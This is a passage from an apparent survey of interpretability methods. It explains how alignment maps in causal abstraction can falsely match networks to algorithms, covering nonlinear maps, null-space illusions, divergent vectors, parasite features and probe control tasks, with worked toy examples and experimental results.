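Suppose an untrained network reads two bits, *a* and *b*. Its random weights produce the activation vector *h* = (0.8*a* − 0.5*b*, 0.3*a* + 0.9*b*), and it outputs True when neuron 1 is above 0.1.

| Input | (*a*, *b*) | Activation vector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | False |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.9) | False |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.3) | True |
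| 4 | (1, 1) | (0.3, 1.2) | True |

The output happens to be True exactly when *a* is 1, so the network solves the task of reporting *a*. A roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes *V*, whether *a* and *b* differ, and then outputs whether *V* differs from *b*. We want a map that makes the network appear to use this algorithm.

We give the vector for input 1 the new coordinates (1, 1), the vector for input 2 the coordinates (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate stands for *V* and the second for everything else. If the base is input 1 and the source is input 2, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (2, 1). No input has these coordinates, so we can choose which activation vector they convert back to. The algorithm takes *V* = 1 from the source and *b* = 0 from the base, and predicts True because they differ. We therefore convert (2, 1) to a vector with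 neuron 1 above 0.1, such as (5, 1).

The table shows the algorithm's prediction for every pair.

| Base | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **False** | True | True | False |
| 2 | True | **False** | False | True |
| 3 | False | True | **True** | False |
| 4 | True | False | False | **True** |

In the four bold entries the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its ordinary answer. We fill in the other 12 with a different vector for each entry, setting neuron 1 to 5 for True and −5 for False. The network then gives the predicted output for all 16 pairs.

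To count as an alignment map, this map must be invertible over the whole plane, which is easy to arrange. It moves our 16 vectors to their new coordinates, moves the 16 points already there into the vacated places, and leaves every other point where it is.

To match the same network to a simpler algorithm, which stores *a* and outputs it, we only have to choose new vectors for eight of the 12 mixed pairs. In both cases, all we needed to know about the network's weights was which vectors lead to True and which to False.

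### From four inputs to all of them

The general proof builds a table like this for every layer that holds a variable. It gives each activation vector that the network produces new coordinates, any one of which identifies the vector. After a swap, the coordinates therefore show which input each part came from. This determines the algorithm's output, and the map converts the swapped coordinates back to an unused activation vector that makes the network produce the same output.

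The proof has to show that the map never runs out of unused vectors. The inputs are countable, so the mixtures that swaps can create are countable too. If one vector makes the network score an answer clearly above the others, all sufficiently close vectors do too, because a network's output changes continuously with its activations. There are uncountably many of these nearby vectors, so the mixtures can't use them all.

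If the algorithm has variables in several layers, a swap in an early layer produces an artificial vector in the next one. Because the network loses no information, each mixture produces a different vector there, so the next layer's table can have a separate entry for it. The spare coordinate in each layer preserves the record of earlier variables.

Sutter and colleagues call this a form of "extreme overfitting", because the map needs perfect information about both the activation vectors it changes and the structure of the network. The map also violates one of the four assumptions behind subspace swaps, that later layers treat the swapped vector normally. It is built to convert each new mixture created by a swap into a vector that the network would not otherwise produce at that layer.

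The table also shows why the fifth assumption matters less than it seems to. The network's own answers determine only the entries where base and source are the same input. These make up 4 of the 16 pairs when there are four inputs, but only one pair in a thousand when there are a thousand inputs, so a network that gave the wrong answer for every input could still reach an IIA of 99.9%.

### Finding such maps by training

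Gradient descent may fail to find a map that exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps on real networks. Their equality network has three layers of 16 neurons. Each of the four objects is a list of four random numbers, and two objects are equal if all four numbers match. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others.

They tested three algorithms: one with both *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, one with only *Y*₁, and one that carries the identity of *x*₁ forward. For the two with equality variables, IIA fell in the third layer when the maps were rotations but not when they were reversible networks. The scores from reversible networks therefore gave no evidence about where the variables are in the network being studied.

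Sutter and colleagues then tried the same thing on equality networks with random weights. For the algorithm with both variables, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. As the network trained, simpler maps also gradually reached higher scores.

IIA for the algorithm that carries *x*₁ forward stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map, even on the trained network. This seems to contradict the theorem. The search for identical activation vectors had found none, so the trained network had apparently not discarded the identity of *x*₁. Sutter and colleagues therefore checked how well the map fitted the swaps it had trained on. IIA on the training data was no higher than 55% with all 1.28 million swaps, but over 99% with only 1,000. They concluded that the map, a reversible network, was probably too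 small to fit the function the theorem requires.

They also found a likely reason this variable is so much harder to fit. In the third layer, the smallest distance between activation vectors was about 0.0003 for inputs that agree on both *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, and about 0.015, or 45 times as large, for inputs that differ on at least one of the two. In the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. The network pushes together inputs that differ only in which objects they contain, so a map that depends on the identity of *x*₁ has to magnify tiny differences.

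This result is somewhat reassuring for users of nonlinear maps, because one algorithm failed to match the network when the map's size was limited. But whether an algorithm matched depended on the map's capacity as well as on the network, and all three might have matched with a bigger map.

### Two algorithms for one network

In the experiments so far, nobody knew for certain which algorithm the trained network used. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks to use a particular one. The task has six objects in three pairs, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other two pairs does too. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then outputs True if either check succeeds. Another, And-Or, checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair does,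 then outputs True if both are true.

They first trained a network on swaps between fixed groups of neurons in its second layer, so that those neurons came to hold the variables of And-Or-And. They then froze the network and searched that layer for both algorithms. They repeated this with a network trained to use And-Or.

| Network trained to use | Rotation, IIA for And-Or-And | Rotation, IIA for And-Or | Reversible network, both algorithms |
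|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| And-Or | about 0.65 | about 1.00 | close to 1.00 |

The rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while the reversible networks could not distinguish the two algorithms. The comparison favours rotations because training had put the variables in separate neurons, where a rotation can easily find them, so it doesn't show that rotations would do as well on a network that had learned a magnitude code. It is still hard to dismiss as evidence against the reversible networks, since they scored nearly 100% for an algorithm that the experimenters had not trained the network to use.

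### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model completes a passage such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana.

Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. In the example, the order is Juana, Kristi, Kristi, Juana, or ABBA for short. If Juana had been the giver, the order would have been ABAB and the answer Kristi. The algorithm outputs the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. If we replace the variable in the example with its value from an ABAB sentence, the answer should change from Juana to Kristi, even if that sentence is about two other people.

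They used four models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the coordinates in a middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with reversible networks as maps, IIA was perfect for all four models before training, when their weights were random and none could do the task. After full training, the two small models had a lower IIA than their random versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training, so their activation vectors point in only a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

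We would expect this if the map itself computes the algorithm, because a random network preserves its input well, while a trained one may discard details that its predictions don't need. If IIA measured how well a model implements the algorithm, we would expect the opposite.

For the 410-million-parameter model, they followed the scores through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

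| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every step, including step 0 |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, rising roughly with the model's accuracy |

Sutter and colleagues suggest that the dip at step 1,000 comes from an early phase of training in which language models tend to predict words from their overall frequency and largely ignore context. The activations may therefore contain little information about who gave what to whom.

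These maps were hard to train. For the smallest random model, the loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then fell suddenly after step 6,000. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five separately trained copies of the largest model, one copy never learned the task. Another learned it, but they found no good map for it. They think this was because they trained the map poorly. A researcher who stopped early could get a low IIA from a map that would eventually have scored 100%, so with flexible maps both high and low scores are hard to interpret.

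### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the nonlinear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network stores in another form, such as the tokens in a magnitude code, but if we allow any map, we will find every variable we look for, even in networks that have learned nothing. We could allow maps of intermediate complexity, but we have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice and never settled it.

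The Pythia results seem to favour linear maps, because their scores rose as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but write that they can't justify it formally. It would be circular to conclude that representations are linear because a method that assumes they are gives sensible results. The linear maps' IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may supply part of the answer.

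They recommend deciding case by case. If there is independent reason to think a feature is linear, it makes sense to use linear maps. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

How much we lose by using only linear maps depends on how common nonlinear variables are. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. They count circles as linear, since a circle lies in a plane. This suggests that linear maps have missed little so far, but nearly all the searches they describe used linear maps, which would not have detected a nonlinear variable.

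### An older argument about walls and programs

Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers have met this problem before. A computational explanation of a mind or machine claims that a physical system implements a program. On the simplest account, a system implements a program if we can pair the system's states with the program's states so that they change in step. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Searle argued that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the steps of a word processor.

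David Chalmers and others replied that implementation requires more than a matching sequence of states. The program's separate parts must correspond to separate parts of the system, with the same causal relations between them. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but the theorem shows that if any invertible map may define the parts, every network that meets the five assumptions still implements every algorithm for its task. Geiger and colleagues describe this as an even stronger triviality argument than the original ones.

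Their own example shows that the problem doesn't depend on bizarre lookup tables. Take a small circuit for hierarchical equality with two internal variables. *D*₁ records whether the first pair matches, and *D*₂ records the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step. The output copies *D*₂, and nothing reads *D*₁. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out, because the second pair matches exactly when *D*₁ equals *D*₂. The map

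φ(*D*₁, *D*₂) = (*D*₁, whether *D*₁ = *D*₂)

is invertible, and its two coordinates are *Y*₁ and *Y*₂.

Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C). Then *D*₁ is True and *D*₂ is False, which the map turns into *Y*₁ = True and *Y*₂ = False. We replace *Y*₁ with False from a source whose first pair doesn't match. Converting (False, False) back gives *D*₁ = False and *D*₂ = True, and the circuit outputs True, as the two-step algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output. But the circuit never takes two steps, and *D*₁ has no effect on its output. The swap succeeds because converting back changes *D*₂, which already holds the final answer.

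Geiger and colleagues ask whether to call this an implementation of the two-step algorithm. For something to represent a property, they require that it carry information about the property, that the system use that information, and that the representation can be wrong. They argue that the circuit does in a sense represent whether the first pair matches, and that it meets all three conditions, provided we treat the representation as an operation on the circuit instead of a set of activation values. This seems to stretch "use" a long way, since the circuit would behave identically if we removed *D*₁.

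They reply to the theorem partly by saying that causal abstraction was only ever meant as a necessary condition. A network implements an algorithm only if some map matches the two, but further conditions may be needed. They mention restricting which parts of a system can count as representations, or finding an account of what a representation means that doesn't rest on its causal role alone. This protects the definition from refutation, but a condition that every competent network satisfies for every algorithm can't help anyone choose between algorithms.

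They also suggest a more positive reading, in which Sutter and colleagues' proof is a recipe for manipulating a competent network so that it acts like a given algorithm. The proof then resembles several theorems showing that any agent that behaves well enough in a certain way must contain some corresponding internal structure, such as a model of its environment. Researchers usually welcome such theorems because they narrow down what a successful agent can be like. The comparison works less well for the experiments, because good behaviour guarantees the structure in those theorems, while random Pythia models matched the algorithm without being able to do the task.

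Geiger and colleagues argue that the most useful way to approach these questions is through generalisation and prediction. An explanation of a network should let us predict what it will do in cases we haven't examined, and a lookup table doesn't let us do that.

### Testing a map on new inputs

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues accept this. If a researcher built the lookup table for inputs 1 to 4, it would have no entry for input 5.

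They tested the reply on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In the main experiments, the test sentences were not in the training data, but the names in them could be. In the new experiment, they trained the maps with one set of names and tested them with another. For the model with random weights, they could no longer find a map that worked, even among the complex ones. For the fully trained model, a reversible network still reached a perfect IIA, and a rotation did reasonably well. The discussion section mentions only the failure with random weights, but the appendix reports both results. The contrast is more informative because testing with new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which the original test could not do.

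This is good evidence that the perfect scores on random language models came from something close to memorisation. The map could learn facts about particular names and use them to work out the answer. With unfamiliar names, the map could succeed only if the network had a general way of tracking who was who, which only the trained model had.

The equality experiments are less encouraging. Each object was a list of random numbers, so the objects in the test swaps were almost certainly new, yet the maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks. They can't have done this by memorising particular objects. A random layer scrambles its input but keeps almost all the information in it, so a flexible map can learn to unscramble the input, compare the objects, and write back a vector that the later layers turn into the right answer. Such a map works on new inputs because it has learned the algorithm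 itself. The Pythia result may differ because of the training data, since the equality maps were trained on new objects in every swap and had to learn a general rule, while a limited list of names can be memorised. If so, a map trained on a much longer list of names might succeed on the random language model too.

A map that generalises can still match a network to the wrong algorithm. In the experiment with And-Or-And and And-Or, Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on newly generated objects, and the reversible networks used as maps matched each trained network to both algorithms. For Pythia, they tested only the algorithm based on the order of the names. The map's perfect score on new names shows that it relied on something the model had learned, but a rival algorithm for the same task might have scored just as well.

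## False matches that linear maps can produce

Linear maps can produce false matches, even though they can't work like the lookup tables used to prove that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They do so in a simpler way. Every swap reads something from the source and writes something into the base, and the network itself may not connect what is read to what is written.

### Swaps that activate a silent direction

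Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied this problem in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that follows attention. An MLP reads the residual stream, computes a vector of hidden neurons that is typically four times as long, multiplies it by a matrix, *W*_out, and adds the result back to the stream. With that ratio, the null space of *W*_out has at least three-quarters as many dimensions as the hidden layer. Changing the hidden activation along a direction in this null space has no effect on later layers.

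A false match can combine two directions:

- a disconnected direction, which differs between inputs but lies in the null space, and
- a dormant direction, which would change the output but has almost the same value on every input.

In a toy version, the network takes a number *x*, stores (*x*, 0, *x*) in three hidden neurons and outputs 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3, so it copies *x*. Neuron 1 is disconnected because it doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 is dormant because it is always 0. Suppose the base is *x* = 1 and the source is *x* = 5, and we replace the base's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's. The base vector (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source. The swap seems to have replaced *x*, but neuron 3, which normally carries *x* to the output, still holds 1. The output changed because the difference in neuron 1 pushed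 neuron 2 to a value it never normally has.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task from the Pythia experiments. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, John hands over a bottle of milk, and the model should name Mary as the person who receives it. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this position in the hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. For each direction, they swapped in the value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John".

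| What the swap copies | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that the later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

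A fall of 100% means the model no longer scores the right name above the wrong one on average, and a negative value means the gap between them grew. Copying a single direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than copying the entire MLP activation, which contains that direction. Most of the effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the null-space part, although that part can't affect the output by itself. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same tests.

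They repeated the experiment with facts in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Swapping along a DAS direction in an MLP made the model give the other fact's answer. Copying the whole MLP activation did almost nothing, and the effect again depended on the null space. They also proved that each such swap has the same effect on the MLP's output as a small permanent change to *W*_out. This may explain why researchers had been able to edit a fact by changing layers that didn't seem to store it.

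Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. Suppose one component writes a feature into the residual stream, a later component reads it, and an unrelated MLP lies between them. The MLP's hidden neurons will usually carry the feature too, because they are computed from the stream. Some combination of those neurons will also write to the direction that the later component reads. DAS can combine the direction that carries the feature with the one that affects the later component, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. Their argument is informal.

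### Whether these directions are illusions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion" and showed that the null space test can also reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the toy network, the obvious direction is neuron 3, and swapping it changes the output from 1 to 5. But the part of neuron 3's direction outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that part changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so by this test 80% of neuron 3's effect is illusory.

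The same calculation gives 1 to 2.6 for the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the supposedly illusory direction does better on the test than the genuine one. If we rescale the remaining part to length one, both directions give the full change, from 1 to 5. Neither version of the test can show which direction is genuine in this network, because real inputs move the activation along (1, 0, 1), which isn't perpendicular to the null space. Wu and colleagues argue that we should expect the same in trained networks, because nothing in training keeps natural variation out of the null space.

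They also argue that the toy network has more than one correct description. Its output, 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3, is equal to

(neuron 1 + neuron 2) − (neuron 1 − neuron 2) + neuron 3,

which for normal inputs is *x* − *x* + *x*. The swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces the first *x*, giving 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this view, it has found a real pathway that another pathway normally cancels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in an earlier and longer version of the paper, had considered this description. They found it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain a pair of variables that cancel exactly. The mathematics is the same either way, so the disagreement is about whether a variable that never affects the output in normal use belongs in an explanation of the network.

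Wu and colleagues also object that the GPT-2 Small result is weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The results on facts are stronger, but for those DAS searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts, which makes accidental success much easier. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which says the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

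### Vectors that the network never produces

The toy swap set neuron 2 to 2, although no input does so. Grant and colleagues call such vectors divergent and measured how often three common methods produce them: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS in the price task. For each method, they computed the earth mover's distance between its vectors and natural ones, which is how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Each method's vectors were further from the natural ones than a second set of natural vectors was. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, since some divergence is harmless.

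Divergence is harmless if it can't affect the computation that a claim is about. If *v* lies in the null space of a matrix *W*, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so adding *v* doesn't affect a claim about the output of *W*, though it could affect a claim about what one neuron contributes to that output. Divergence is also harmless when later layers use only the signs of coordinates. A swap may then combine a large value of one variable with an unusually small value of the other, but the output is still normal if the signs are.

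Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs of that kind never activate. Grant and colleagues built an example with four inputs to a layer and three hidden neurons:

- neuron 1 = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- neuron 2 = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)
- neuron 3 = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The network answers A if the three neurons add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. The activation vectors for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the averages for A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Neurons 1 and 2 are then 0, and neuron 3 is 0.5. The network answers A, as the experimenter wanted, but only because of neuron 3, which is 0 for all four original vectors.

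Such a change may also have effects that don't show up in the original test. Grant and colleagues added a later layer that combines neuron 3 with a number from the context. When that number was between 0.75 and 1, the altered vector made the network choose a third answer, C, which no natural vector in the example would do. Finding every such effect would mean testing every possible context.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of the alignment map. For each swap, they averaged the natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalised the distance between that average and the swapped vector. In the price task, a small penalty brought the swapped vectors closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In an artificial ten-class problem, using the penalty instead of the usual training signal reduced the distance from 0.032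 to 0.007 and raised IIA slightly to 0.999. The resulting maps also transferred better to classes they hadn't been trained on. Grant and colleagues caution that less divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, and that they have no general way to identify harmful cases.

### Parasite features

The linear false matches described so far depend on vectors that the network never produces. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a false match can also use directions that are active when the network runs normally. They first add one neuron to a copy of an English language model. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject, but no later layer reads it, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

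We can reduce this to two numbers, *h* = (*g*, *n*). The first, *g*, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The network outputs a singular verb when *n* is negative and a plural one when *n* is positive, regardless of *g*. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1), so both take a singular verb.

Now use the invertible linear map

*z*₁ = *g* + *n*, *z*₂ = *g*.

The base "the man" has coordinates (−2, −1), and the source "the woman" has (0, 1). Copying *z*₁ from the source gives (0, −1). Converting back gives *g* = *z*₂ = −1 and *n* = *z*₁ − *z*₂ = 1, so the new vector is (−1, 1) and the network chooses a plural verb. The swap turns a difference in gender into a change in number, so gender seems to control verb number even though the network never uses gender.

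Looking for unnatural vectors would not expose this match, because (−1, 1) is the vector the network normally produces for "the men", though it never produces it for "the man". Copying both coordinates from the source does expose it, since the result is (1, −1) and the verb stays singular. As with GPT-2's MLP, copying more of the activation has less effect.

Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a false match that joins a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some feature, to a steering direction, which changes the output in a predictable way, although the network doesn't connect the two. Makelov and colleagues' illusions are a special case where the discriminative direction lies in the null space and the steering direction is dormant. In general, the network may use both directions, but for different purposes. For example, a language model needs the subject's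 gender to choose between "he" and "she", but not to choose between "is" and "are".

#### Three conditions

Let *d* be the discriminative direction and *s* the steering direction, both of length one. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join them if three conditions hold:

1. **Steering.** The output shows one behaviour whenever *s*·*h* is above a threshold δₛ, and the other whenever it is below −δₛ.
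2. **Discrimination.** *d*·*h* is above δ_d for every input with the feature and below −δ_d for every input without it.
3. **Separation.** gap / spread > (max + δₛ) / 2δ_d. Here "gap" is the smallest distance from any natural activation to a steering threshold, "max" is the largest size of *s*·*h*, and "spread" is the largest difference along *d* between inputs of the same kind.

If *d* and *s* are perpendicular, the swap that the proof constructs is

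*h*_new = *h*_base + (*d*·*h*_source − *d*·*h*_base)(*d* + λ*s*).

The swap multiplies the difference between the inputs along *d* by λ and moves the base by that amount along *s*. The third condition ensures that a suitable λ exists. Suppose that δₛ = 0.5, δ_d = 1, and *s*·*h* is always between 1 and 2 in size. The gap is then 0.5 and the maximum is 2. Inputs of different kinds are more than 2 apart along *d*, and a swap between them may have to move the base by 2.5 along *s*, so λ must be at least 1.25. If inputs of the same kind differ by up to 0.2 along *d*, λ must also be below 2.5, or a swap between them could change the output. Any value between 1.25 and 2.5 works. If inputs of the same kind differed by up to 0.5 instead, λ would have to be below 1, and this construction would fail.

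These conditions don't require the two features to be related. But the proof also requires the network to already give the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, a condition the theorem doesn't list. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so a network that outputs "the woman is" can't fully match an algorithm that outputs "the woman are". Checking the network's answers on ordinary inputs would therefore rule out the gender algorithm, but not a parasite feature for a task that the network solves.

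Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference. In the two-number example, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 from "the woman" into "the man" gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between singular and plural. If *g* were −3 and 3 instead, the swap would give (0, 2), making the verb plural. Rotations can also produce parasite features if the inputs differ enough along the discriminative direction.

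#### Gender and verb number in Pythia

To test this in real models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the activation vector, applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates of the result, and swapped one of those coordinates. They compared this with an ordinary one-dimensional DAS swap.

The first task was the gender example, with prompts such as "The woman next to the counter". They used Pythia-1B, which handles both gender and number agreement well. They trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences, tested it on 50 others, and measured how much the swap raised the odds of the intended verb form. The richer map had a strong effect in many layers. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

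The gap between the richer map and a rotation depended on the model. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best score was 2.83 for the richer map and 2.03 for a rotation. The scores are natural logarithms, so these swaps multiplied the odds by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the richer map scored 2.46 and a rotation 2.53, so rotations did as well. Sutter and colleagues suggest that rotations may have found parasite features in that model, or that parasite features become easier to find as models grow, but they don't settle the question.

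#### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would propose the gender algorithm, so a match to it does little harm. The second task is more worrying because its causal model is plausible. To add two-digit numbers, a model could compute the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits, and a carry variable that is true when the ones digits add up to more than 9. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer to 81.

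Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of these sums correctly, but rotations couldn't isolate the carry on the MIB benchmark. Sutter and colleagues couldn't isolate it with rotations either, but their richer map was much more successful and worked best in layer 20. One explanation is that the model has a carry variable that rotations miss. Sutter and colleagues ran several checks to see whether the match was a parasite feature instead.

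The first check was to train the same kind of map to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. A carry is worth exactly 10, so changing it should not change the answer by 7, for example. Yet the maps succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases for every number. The match for 10 may still be real, but it is weak evidence, because the method would have succeeded whether or not it was.

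They then mapped the model's outputs over the plane formed by the two coordinates. For each point in the plane, they chose a random prompt, moved its activation to that point and recorded how much the answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, so giving a prompt without a carry the coordinates of a prompt with one didn't change its answer. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they moved the activation along the other diagonal, away from where natural prompts lie. The gender task showed the same pattern. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, each group lay in the region that produced the matching output, as expected for a real feature.

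Finally, they removed the plane from the activation vector. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The drop was slightly larger than chance would suggest, but most of the model's ability to add didn't depend on this plane. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop doesn't prove that the plane is unused. The result also applies only to layer 20. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds in layer 18 when it answers questions about months, so it may have already used the carry by layer 20.

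#### Testing on new words

A parasite feature can also generalise. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is" and trained a map to link the subject's topic to the sentiment. Entertainment topics were supposed to make the answer "positive", and food topics "negative". On sentences made entirely from new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The match was imperfect, because swaps between two subjects on the same topic also shifted the answer.

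Testing with new names exposed the false match between the random Pythia model and the algorithm based on name order. A similar test wouldn't expose this one, because the model does represent the topic and sentiment of words that the map hasn't seen. The match is wrong only about the link between topic and sentiment, which is the same for every word.

### How common are parasite features?

Sutter and colleagues think that parasite features are probably widespread, since the theorem's conditions seem easy to meet and they found examples without much difficulty. But they built most of their tasks to be parasitic, and the carry is their only example of a causal model that researchers had proposed independently. Their results show that such matches are easy to create, but not how many published results are false. Makelov and colleagues' argument that illusions are widespread has the same limitation,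 because they showed illusions in only two tasks.

It is also unclear what makes a match parasitic, because the definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues say is hard to define in a deep network. They offer two conditions that they believe are generally sufficient. One is that the directions represent unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output. Neither condition is necessary, since a network may process two related features separately, or two directions may interact in ways that other parts of the network cancel out.

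The first condition helps least when the features are closely related, which is when we need it most. The carry raises the tens digit by one, so we can't call this match parasitic on the grounds that the two features are unrelated. That conclusion depends instead on the second condition and on the experiments, which show only that this plane doesn't hold a carry that the model uses at layer 20. Sutter and colleagues note that even if the map that seemed to find a feature was parasitic, the feature could still exist in another form, such as a nonlinear one.

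## How to choose a map and check the match

An unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm, and even a small linear map can link directions that are separate in the network. Researchers therefore need a reason to prefer one family of maps and ways to tell a real match from a false one. Researchers who trained probes had already faced a similar problem, because a large enough probe can learn a concept itself instead of reading it from the network.

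### The dispute about probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. Their probes labelled words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. These labels don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

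| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden neurons to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the memorisation task. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

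This also means that the control score depends partly on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where this dependence made the score contradict the paper's other tests. A prompt-based probing method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison.

A control also has to test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis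 scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

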